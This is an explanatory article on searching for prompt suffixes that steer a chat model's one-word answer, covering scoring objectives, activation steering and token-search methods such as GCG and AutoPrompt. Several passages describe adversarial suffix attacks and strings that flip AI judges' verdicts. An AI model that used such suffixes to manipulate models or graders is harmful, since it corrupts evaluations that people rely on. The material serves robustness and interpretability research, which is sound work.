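# Optimising prompts to steer a chat model's one-word answers: objectives that combine target log-probability with activations, and the shortcuts they reward

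## How a searched-for prompt can change a one-word answer

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. A program starts with a prompt, tries many small changes, scores each result and keeps the changes that score best. The simplest target is a single word, because the probability of that word then measures success. Researchers also score prompts by the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and some combine the two scores. Because the program keeps whatever scores well, it often finds a prompt that works in a way its designer did not intend.

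In an invented example, someone asks a chat model, "Which season is best? Answer in one word." The search program may only add tokens, called the suffix, after the question. The designer of the search wants a suffix that makes the model represent cold, and wants that representation to lead it to answer "Winter". This chain is the intended cause. Nobody has run this experiment, and its numbers are also invented.

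### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. "Winter" and "winter" are usually different tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and it first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers.

Before a chat model reads a question, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of extra tokens that mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. In the season example, the model reads some opening markers, the question, the suffix, and then markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The answer position is at the end of this sequence, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Templates differ between models in ways that can cause mistakes in experiments. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*,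 a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, built one set of vectors from the last token before the reply for most models, but from the fifth-last token for the Qwen3 models, whose template inserts an empty block for reasoning. A model that reasons in writing may put hundreds of its own tokens between the suffix and the answer, so the simplest experiments use models that answer immediately.

For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a raw score at the answer position, the logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

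$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only four tokens have any real chance: "Summer" with a logit of 4.0, "Spring" with 3.5, "Autumn" with 3.0 and "Winter" with 2.0. "Winter" then gets a probability of about 6%. A suffix that lifts its logit to 5.0 and leaves the others alone takes it to about 58%. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability.

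A much cruder way to get the same shift is to change the token's logit directly. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that adds a number between -100 and 100 to the logit of any token the developer names. Values near the ends of that range amount to banning the token or forcing it. A developer could force "Winter" this way and learn nothing about the model. A suffix can be more informative because it has to produce the shift through the model's own computation.

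### Layers, activations and directions

That computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model holds a vector, the activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older model, it has 1,600 numbers. Each layer updates it in two steps, which Akar writes out (leaving aside some rescaling) roughly as follows, with $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at position $i$ entering layer $\ell$:

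$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first step, attention, brings in information from the positions up to and including $i$. The second, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the position's existing vector, so a change at one layer carries forward to all later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the answer position into logits.

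The suffix can therefore affect the answer only through the model's activations. Words about frost change the activations at their own positions, attention carries some of that change to the answer position, and the later layers turn it into logits. If the model "represents cold" in a way that affects the reply, some trace of that representation should be detectable along this path.

To read it, the designer needs a vector that stands for cold. The usual method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models store many concepts as directions in activation space. One collects two sets of texts, $D_+$ with the concept and $D_-$ without it, records the activation $h$ at one layer and position for each text, and subtracts the averages:

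$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y)$$

In the season example, $D_+$ holds texts about cold weather and $D_-$ holds texts about warm weather. Features that the two sets share, such as being English sentences about the weather, should cancel, leaving something like temperature.

It cancels only if the sets match in everything else. If the cold texts are also about skiing, skiing ends up in $v$. If they contain the word "winter", $v$ partly represents the answer itself, and the designer can no longer tell the cause from its effect. So neither set can contain season names. The choice of opposite also matters, because an activation can move along "cold minus warm" by becoming colder or just less warm.

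Published directions differ in what they compare a concept with. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", a single pair of opposites. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a neutral comparison. It takes the activation at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracts the average last-token activation for 152 neutral words. The second method would give a direction for cold itself, but it would also pick up whatever distinguishes a request from a word on its own.

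### Steering and prompt search

A direction can do more than measure. Steering means adding it to the activations while the model runs,

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Turner and colleagues built a direction for weddings and added it at various layers of GPT-2-XL. At the best layer more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. To steer in the season example, one would ask the question with no suffix at all and add some multiple of the cold direction.

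In prompt search, the program chooses the suffix tokens, and the model computes everything else, including its activations, as it would for any user. Turner and colleagues list the prompt and the activations as separate places to intervene on a model, along with its weights, its input vectors and the procedure that picks output tokens.

Prompting and steering can produce the same reply from different internal states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations by running the same reply with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a prompt that asked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the change was strong at some tokens of the reply and almost absent at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token.

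Steering can also make a model produce outputs it would not normally give. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions like "What is four days after Monday?" Moving the activations in a straight line gave outputs far from the model's natural ones, while moving them along a curve fitted to its natural activations kept the outputs close. Seasons form a cycle, as weekdays do, so moving activations in a straight line from warm to cold may well cause the same problem.

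Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a stronger result: almost surely, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Prompts are sequences drawn from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of those points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers vectors built as differences of averages, and it assumes that activations are exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. Their experiments were consistent with the proof. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary, one position after another, recovered the original prompts from the ordinary activations of three small models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations.

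An exact match is a very demanding standard, and a suffix might still do what steering does without meeting it. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for later work, but Akar's results suggest that a near-match can be enough. Akar's thesis takes a steering vector for answering in German and searches for 20-token suffixes that bring the activations just before the reply close to their steered values. With these suffixes, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered 86.7% of 30 English prompts in German. Adding the vector directly at those positions gave 90%. The gap between prompting and steering was much wider for another behaviour that Akar tried, so German may be an easy case. The success rate also doesn't show whether a suffix acts like the vector or just works as a request for German.

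### Why people run these searches

One reason to search for such prompts is to test robustness. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *ContextBench* that a model may behave badly only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. A search can look for those contexts before the model is released. One part of their benchmark, similar to the season example, has 500 short stories in which the search may rewrite one sentence to change the model's next word. In one story, a hiker checks the forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit, and the next word is either "triumphant" or "injured". The search made the hiker check the weather "meticulously yet" choose "unsuitable gear", which favours "injured" for a reason any reader can follow. The same worry applies to models that grade other systems' work with a bare "Yes" or "No", because a verdict that an irrelevant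 string can flip is of little use.

Other researchers search for prompts to learn what a part of a model responds to. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for prompts that strongly activate single neurons in Pythia-12B. One neuron responded to phrases like "for example", to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to "i.e. for example". Someone looking through ordinary text for passages that activate the neuron would probably never find that last phrase. Thompson and colleagues call this dreaming, after similar work on image models, and distinguish it from adversarial attacks, which target a model's output rather than its internals. A search that scores both the word "Winter" and the representation of cold combines the two.

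The third use, testing whether a representation drives an answer or merely tends to be present when the model gives it, is the hardest to get right. Steering seems the more direct test because it changes the representation and leaves the question alone, but if no prompt can produce the steered state, the result may reveal little about how the model works in ordinary use. A suffix keeps the model in states that real inputs produce, but it changes much besides the representation of interest, and any of those changes could have led the model to answer "Winter". A researcher with the necessary access would do well to try both.

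### What access each method needs

| What the experimenter has | What is possible |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Steering, activation scores, answer scores, and searches guided by gradients (the slope of the score with respect to the input) |
| Probabilities of output tokens | Answer scores, and searches that try changes without gradients |
| Text replies only | Counting how often the reply is "Winter" over repeated runs |

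Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow everything in the table. Commercial services offer much less, and O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* argues that this is a policy choice by the providers, since the models compute the probabilities anyway. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If "Winter" is not among them, the search has no score to improve. For OpenAI's newer models, according to its *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the request for log-probabilities as "Ignored".

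Using a finished suffix doesn't require this access, because anyone can paste it into a chat window. A team can therefore search for a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one, though it may not work there.

### Two suffixes that give the same answer

Suppose the search for a suffix that makes the model answer "Winter" finds two. One is a sentence about frost on the windows and a frozen pond, and the other is "reply Winter". Each raises the probability of "Winter" from 6% to 58%, so both get the same answer score. But the second suffix works because chat models follow instructions, while the designer wanted the answer to come from a representation of cold.

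Measuring the activations is of limited help, because "winter" is itself a word about cold and the instruction probably moves the activations along the cold direction too. The frost sentence doesn't prove the designer right either. The model may have learned only that "winter" often appears near "frost", without making any judgement about seasons. It might even answer "Summer", as a person with cold hands might. A high score therefore doesn't confirm that the intended cause produced the answer.

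A search is likely to find the blunt suffix unless a rule forbids it. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B produce a given word, such as "dog", they had to reject every candidate that contained the word, because otherwise the search often just repeated "dog" several times.

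## Scoring the answer: log-probability, logit gap and margin

A search program needs a single score to compare suffixes. Researchers mostly use the target answer's log-probability, logit gap or margin rather than its probability. All three are computed from the same logits at the answer position, but they can rank suffixes differently.

### The three formulas

In the notation of the softmax formula, with $t$ as the target token "Winter", the target log-probability is

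$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so every competing token counts, and likely ones count most. The logit gap compares the target with one named alternative $r$, such as "Summer":

$$g = z_t - z_r = \log\frac{p_t}{p_r}$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the gap in this sense, as the log-odds between two names that a model might produce next. A gap of 2 makes the target about 7.4 times as probable as the alternative, whatever the rest of the vocabulary does. The margin compares the target with its strongest rival, whichever token that is:

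$$m = z_t - \max_{j \neq t} z_j$$

Thompson and colleagues maximised the margin when searching for prompts that make Pythia-12B produce "dog". A positive margin means that the target is the most likely next token, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, will produce it.

In this example, a model asked for the best season gives "Spring" a logit of 2, "Summer" 1, "Autumn" 3 and "Winter" 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The table shows what three suffixes might do to these logits.

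| Logits after the suffix | Probability of "Winter" | Log-probability | Gap to "Summer" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.032 | -3.44 | -1 | -3 |
| "Winter" rises to 4 | 0.644 | -0.44 | +3 | +1 |
| "Summer" falls to -3 | 0.035 | -3.35 | +3 | -3 |
| "Winter" rises to 2.9 | 0.376 | -0.98 | +1.9 | -0.1 |

The suffix that raises the "Winter" logit to 4 and the one that lowers the "Summer" logit to -3 produce the same logit gap, but only the first makes the model answer "Winter". With the second, the model still answers "Autumn".

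Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this in experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. Anything that damages the model and pushes its output towards uniform will lower a rival that started out strong, and so raise the gap. They advise checking the two answers' logits separately. They still trust the gap more than other measures when the measures disagree, because it cancels out whatever raises both answers together. That suits their aim of finding the parts of a model that choose between two answers. But a suffix has to make the target answer beat every other token, not only the rival, so the gap is a safe objective only when the model has just two answers available.

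The log-probability has the opposite weakness. It can improve because the target's logit rose or because some rivals' logits fell, and you can't tell which from the log-probability alone. When the logit for "Summer" fell, the log-probability rose slightly, from -3.44 to -3.35, although the model was no closer to answering "Winter".

The margin compares the target only with its top rival. If all four seasons are nearly tied and "Winter" leads by 0.1, the margin is positive but the probability of "Winter" is only about 27%. The model then answers "Winter" every time with greedy decoding, but only about one time in four if it samples in proportion to the probabilities.

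### A better score with the same answer

In the last row of the table, the log-probability has improved from -3.44 to -0.98, an almost twelvefold increase in probability. With greedy decoding the model still answers "Autumn", as it did with no suffix, but with sampling the suffix makes the target word much more likely to appear. An improved score therefore means little without the decoding rule.

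Counting how often the model gives the target answer would avoid the confusion, but a count is a poor guide for a search. It stays at zero until some suffix produces that answer, so it can't show which of the failed suffixes came closer. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about accuracy, which they consider better suited to confirming a finding than to exploring. A search can use a continuous score instead, as long as someone then runs the finished suffix and reads the replies.

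The choice between logits and probabilities can also change a conclusion. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), probability made the last token of a sentence's subject look much more important than the logit gap did. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives a reason to look at both. Logits can show that part of a model pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability was already near zero and could barely fall further. But probabilities are easier to compare between models, because different models have logits on different scales.

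### Why the log-probability's slope fades

Many searches use the gradient, or slope, of the score to guess which changes will help. Differentiating the log-probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

When the logit for "Winter" is 0, the slope of its log-probability with respect to that logit is 0.97. The slope falls to 0.36 when the logit reaches 4, and to 0.01 at 8, where the probability is 99%. The slopes with respect to the rivals' logits shrink too. But the logit gap and the margin each keep a slope of 1 with respect to the target's logit, however likely the target becomes.

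The raw probability is a worse objective than the log-probability at the start of a search, because its slope with respect to the target's logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$. When the target's probability is one in a million, this slope is also about one in a million, while the slope of the log-probability is almost 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a study of small changes that make image classifiers give a chosen wrong label, shows this problem. One of its objectives used the target's probability directly and needed an average weight of about a million against the penalty for altering the image.

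The same study compared seven objectives. A version of the margin worked best, and cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability, worked worst. Later work on image classifiers attributes cross-entropy's poor results to its shrinking gradient. According to *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), cross-entropy makes the margin grow quickly and then stall.

*S4ST* (2024) describes one remedy, maximising the target's logit alone. This is risky in a language model because a suffix can raise every logit by the same amount without changing the model's output probabilities.

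The fading hardly matters for a suffix when there is a single question and a single answer score. The log-probability rises and falls with the target's log-odds against everything else, $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, which don't level off. The two scores therefore rank any set of suffixes identically, and their gradients differ only in length. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search over tokens, needs only the ranking. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes GCG as using the gradient to list promising replacements, then computing the true score of each one it tries and keeping the best.

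The length of the gradient matters when the program adds the answer score to another score, such as one for other questions or for activations. The image study had this problem because it combined every objective with a penalty on changes to the image.

A score that never levels off keeps rewarding a bigger effect after the answer has changed. Even a score that does level off, such as cross-entropy, can overshoot. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied a related case, in which training picks out part of a model's internal state to copy from one run into another. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one direction trained with cross-entropy moved the log-odds three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess, and this held across fourteen models. These experiments changed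 activations directly, which gives far more freedom than choosing tokens. Still, someone who wants a suffix that works by a natural route has little reason to ask for the largest possible margin. The program could, for example, reward the margin only up to 2.

### The gap as a direction

The gap has a simple form inside the model. Let $h$ be the activation at the answer position after the last layer and after the final normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. The model stores a fixed vector $w_j$ for each token and computes its logit as $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant that is zero in many models. Subtracting the logit of "No" from that of "Yes" gives

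$$g = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{yes}} - b_{\text{no}})$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $w_{\text{yes}} = (1, 2)$, $w_{\text{no}} = (1, -1)$, $h = (5, 0.5)$ and no constants. The logits are 6 and 4.5, so the gap is 1.5. The difference between the two token vectors is $(0, 3)$, so the first number in $h$ adds 5 to both logits and doesn't affect the gap.

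The gap therefore measures the activation along a direction that can be computed directly from the model's weights, without contrasting sets of texts. But this is a direction for answering "Yes" rather than "No", and a large gap doesn't explain why the model favours "Yes". The margin has the same form as long as the strongest competing answer stays the same, while the log-probability is not linear in the activation.

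$h$ has to be defined carefully because of normalisation. The gap isn't a linear function of the vector before that step, because the rescaling depends on the whole vector. A suffix that adds a large vector unrelated to either answer can shrink the gap, because rescaling the total to a standard size then shrinks the components that separate the two answers. Gemma 2 models also replace each final logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between -30 and 30, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on them. Raw logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, so a gap of 5 shrinks to 3, but the order of the tokens never changes.

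### Which tokens count as the answer

A reader treats "Winter", "winter" and " Winter" with a leading space as the same answer, but a model usually has a separate token for each. Suppose "Winter" has a probability of 0.30, "winter" 0.25 and "Autumn" 0.35. Winter is the most likely answer, with a combined probability of 0.55, but greedy decoding outputs "Autumn". A search that scores only "Winter" could also raise its score by moving probability from "winter" to "Winter", which changes only the capitalisation.

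Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this splitting of probability between forms such as "computer" and "PC". The usual repair is to add up the forms. If $V$ is the set of tokens that count as the answer, the score becomes

$$\log \sum_{v \in V} p_v$$

An explicit list of accepted tokens is a safer choice for $V$ than a rule that matches prefixes. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, added up the probabilities of the tokens for "YES" and for "NO" when a model judged answers to maths problems. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, a rule that accepts anything beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens, including " November". This was harmless in their data, where switching to exact matches changed the score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by about 0.001 at most, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mistake matters more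 in a prompt search, which looks for unusual inputs that score well, because a prompt that makes the model say "November" would score well as a "no".

Leading spaces can matter even in ordinary data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) scored multiple-choice answers from 15 models using either the token for "D" or the token for " D". The choice shifted accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model ranked first. One can find the right token for a chat model by asking it questions that it already answers with the target word and checking which token it produces.

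Synonyms are harder to list, but sometimes the missing ones can't change which answer comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) tests for this by checking whether the probability left for unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If winter has 55% in all its forms, autumn 30% and everything else 15%, winter stays ahead even if all of the 15% meant autumn.

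### Answers of several tokens

Some one-word answers take more than one token. If a model splits "Winter" into "Win" and "ter", a score on "Win" alone also rewards "Windy". The full log-probability adds up the steps, with each token conditional on those before it:

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the suffix. At each step, the program feeds the model the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. GCG uses the same sum when its target is a phrase.

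The summed log-probability can hide a weak step. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 multiply to 0.36, as do 0.9 and 0.4. Greedy decoding must produce the word in the first case, because no other token can exceed 0.4 at either step, but in the second case another token may be more probable at the second step. Using the smallest margin across the steps avoids this, because greedy decoding produces the whole word exactly when every step has a positive margin.

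Including the assistant's end-of-turn marker in the target also helps. Otherwise, "Winter" and "Winter is overrated, so Summer" get the same score.

### Several questions at once

A suffix that works for one wording of a question may fail for another, so searches often average the score over paraphrases or over different questions. The choice of score can change which suffix ranks higher. Suppose one suffix gives "Winter" a probability of 0.9 on one paraphrase and 0.01 on another, and a second suffix gives 0.3 on both. The first has the higher average probability (0.455 against 0.3), but the second has the higher average log-probability (-1.20 against -2.36), because the logarithm drops steeply as probability approaches zero. Under greedy decoding, however, the second suffix may never produce the answer, while the first produces it on one of the two paraphrases.

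Gaps can mislead in the other direction. If four questions have a gap of -1 and one has a gap of +20, the average is +3.2, although the suffix fails on four of the five. Capping each question's gap would help, and so would counting successes first. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) ranks strings by the number of prompts they flip and uses the average gap only to break ties.

### When the first token is not the answer

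All of these scores depend on the model's first token being its answer, or the start of it. Chat models often start with something else. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what such models go on to write. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways the first token can mislead. The most likely first token may not be a valid answer, as when a reply begins "I believe", or it may only look like one, as with the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

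The logit gap can be especially misleading because it compares two answers even when the model would have produced neither. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and told them to reply with one character. On a set of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have started their reply with something other than either verdict character on 12% to 49% of the pairs. On these 924 pairs, taking the verdict with the larger logit gave a result that reversed 90% of the time when the two responses swapped places, compared with 48% when the model could write out its reply. Nearly all of those reversals came from picking whichever response appeared first. A search that raised the gap on such a pair would be optimising a number with little connection to the model's eventual verdict.

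The margin at least reflects the problem, because an opening word such as "I" counts as a competing token. But it can't detect whether the model reverses its verdict later in the answer. Even when the first token was a verdict, the models Villuri and colleagues tested went on to reach the opposite one in up to 5.5% of cases.

One fix is to write the opening of the model's reply. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the assistant's turn. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid option rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Phi-4 reached only 41.2%. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues got 99.8% from the same Llama model on a different task, with no inserted opening. Since a suffix is part of the prompt, it can change the rate, which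 should therefore be checked both before and after the search.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to score. A short token limit doesn't help: in *SLMJury* (2026), models that always reason used up a ten-token allowance before reaching a verdict. We can score the verdict token after the reasoning, but by then the verdict is largely settled. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning often concentrates the probability on fewer verdicts, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the verdict token merely transcribes a decision already made in the text.

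What the designer wants is the probability of the answer over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(t \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ runs over possible reasoning texts. Nobody can compute this sum in full. Fixing one reasoning text and optimising the suffix around it is cheap, but with a new suffix the model would probably have reasoned differently. The alternative is to run the model many times and count. With 100 runs per suffix, an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of five percentage points, which is too coarse to detect a gain of one or two points from changing a single token.

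## Searching over tokens

Once the designer has chosen a score, the program has to search for suffixes that improve it. It can't try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. A program computes the slope of a loss (a number to make small) with respect to each adjustable number in the network, then changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The negative log-probability of "Winter" would serve as a loss, but a suffix is made of tokens, which can't change by small amounts. A program can replace "frost" with "ice", but it can't go 1% of the way from one to the other. It could slightly change the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token, but the new vector would almost certainly not belong to any token, so no text would produce it.

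Many token searches therefore use the gradient only to guess which whole-token replacements are worth trying.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to fool a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" changed the classifier's label for one story from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The method estimated the effect of every possible replacement from one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Testing each replacement directly would have taken a separate forward pass. When one change wasn't enough, the method combined several using beam search, which keeps multiple partial solutions at once.

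*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adds tokens to a text instead of altering it. It searches for a few "trigger" tokens that make a fill-in-the-blank model predict the right word for many different inputs. At each step, it picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the token there, and then computes the true score of each. For judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa, the best trigger was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

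*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which differs from AutoPrompt mainly by comparing replacements at all positions in the same step. The paper tested how often each method could force a model to output an exact string, using 512 candidates per step for both. With Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. GCG probably did better because some positions have no useful replacement at a given step, and AutoPrompt can spend the whole step on one of them.

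### One step of GCG

A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's embedding table gives that token's embedding. The program can therefore compute a gradient with respect to the vector's entries, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real tokens.

Let $a$ be the current suffix, $a_r$ its token at position $r$, $E_v$ the embedding of token $v$, and $\nabla_{u_r}\mathcal{L}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $r$. The derivative for token $v$'s entry in the one-hot vector is $E_v \cdot \nabla_{u_r}\mathcal{L}$. Replacing $a_r$ with $v$ switches one entry on and another off, so the estimated change in the loss is

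$$\mathcal{L}(a_{r \leftarrow v}) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (E_v - E_{a_r}) \cdot \nabla_{u_r}\mathcal{L}(a)$$

This is a first-order estimate: it assumes the loss changes linearly between the current token and the new one. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all positions, and calculating the estimates from them takes only multiplication.

At each position, the program shortlists the $k$ tokens with the lowest estimates. Zou and colleagues used 20 positions and a $k$ of 256, which gives 5,120 possible replacements. The program then builds 512 candidate suffixes. Each one, as Akar describes, replaces the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. The program runs the model on every candidate, computes the true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, testing 256,000 suffixes in all. With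 a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible one-token replacement would take 640,000 runs per step.

For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss for "Winter" depends on the embedding at one suffix position:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = 2.8 - x - y + 0.5x^2 + 0.125y^2$$

The current token is "the", with embedding $(0, 0)$. Its loss is 2.8, so "Winter" has a probability of about 6%. The gradient is $(-1, -1)$, so replacing "the" with a token whose embedding is $(x, y)$ changes the loss by an estimated $-x - y$.

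| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change | New probability of "Winter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "July" | (2.4, 0) | -2.4 | +0.48 | 4% |
| "frost" | (0, 2) | -2.0 | -1.5 | 27% |
| "candle" | (1, 0) | -1.0 | -0.5 | 10% |

The estimate ranks "July" first, but "July" makes "Winter" less likely. The loss falls as $x$ grows from 0 to 1 and then rises again, and the gradient at "the" does not reflect the later rise. Computing the true losses reveals the mistake, and the program keeps "frost". With a shortlist of one token, it would have tested only "July".

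GCG would also have accepted "July", because the published version keeps the best candidate in each batch without comparing it with the current suffix. The program should therefore store the best suffix it has seen. A version of AutoPrompt in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) ignores replacements that don't improve the loss, which is safer but makes the search more likely to get stuck. Accepting worse suffixes may explain GCG's poor result in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), which ran it on four phrases that a plain greedy search had already optimised to get high ranks from an AI judge. GCG slightly improved one phrase and made the other three worse.

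The estimate is a rough guide in real models. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested it on Gemma 2 2B, using a score based on activations rather than an answer. They drew replacements from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded which ones helped. Tokens near the top of the list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, though they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient also ranked some useful tokens very low, mostly punctuation and formatting. That could matter, because when Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens one at a time from prompts found by GCG, the most influential token was more often punctuation than any other type.

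### Soft prompts and relaxations

Another approach is to optimise a soft prompt, a sequence of input vectors that can take any value, by gradient descent and convert it to real tokens afterwards. In the worked example, gradient descent would move the embedding to $(1, 4)$, where the loss is 0.3 and the probability of "Winter" is 74%. Rounding to the nearest real token, "frost", lowers the probability to 27%.

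Relaxations stay closer to real tokens by using a weighted mixture of token embeddings at each position. Many push the weights towards a single token as the search goes on. A mixture can still have effects that no single token has. For example, three parts "frost" to one part "July" gives "Winter" a probability of 31%, more than any of the three replacements does alone. *LatentPrompt* (2025) mentions in its review of earlier methods that rounding can also make a search unstable.

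Both approaches need the model's weights. A soft prompt is enough to find out whether any input vectors could produce an answer. But nobody can paste one into a chat window, and, like steering, it may put the model into states that no text produces.

The early evidence was against relaxations. Zou and colleagues tested two, PEZ and GBDA, on the same exact strings as GCG, and neither produced any of them. Newer relaxations do much better. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 search methods, giving each the same amount of computation to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output 10 random tokens, with no other text in the prompt. Averaged over five models, two relaxations, PGD and ADC, did about as well as GCG, but results varied widely between models. ADC reached a lower loss than GCG on Gemma-2-2B (0.27 against 1.78) but a higher one on Qwen-2.5-7B (8.62 against 7.62).

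### Searching without gradients

An experimenter who sees only output probabilities can still use random search, which changes a few tokens and keeps the new suffix if it scores better. Evolutionary search keeps a population of suffixes. In each generation, it changes some tokens at random, often combines parts of two suffixes, scores the results and keeps the best. It needs the target's log-probability for every suffix it scores.

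Beam search uses the model's own predictions to propose better candidates. BEAST, a 2024 method, starts with a set of short sequences, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. A single forward pass both scores a sequence and supplies the predictions for extending it. The results usually read more like ordinary text than GCG's do. But BEAST only adds tokens at the end, so it can't change a poor early choice. Chat services usually return predictions only for the model's reply, not the user's message, so an outside experimenter would need another model to propose tokens.

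The table gives the average losses from *Claudini*, where lower is better.

| Method | What it needs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 4.4 |
| PGD (relaxation) | Gradients | 4.4 |
| ADC (relaxation) | Gradients | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradients | 9.2 |
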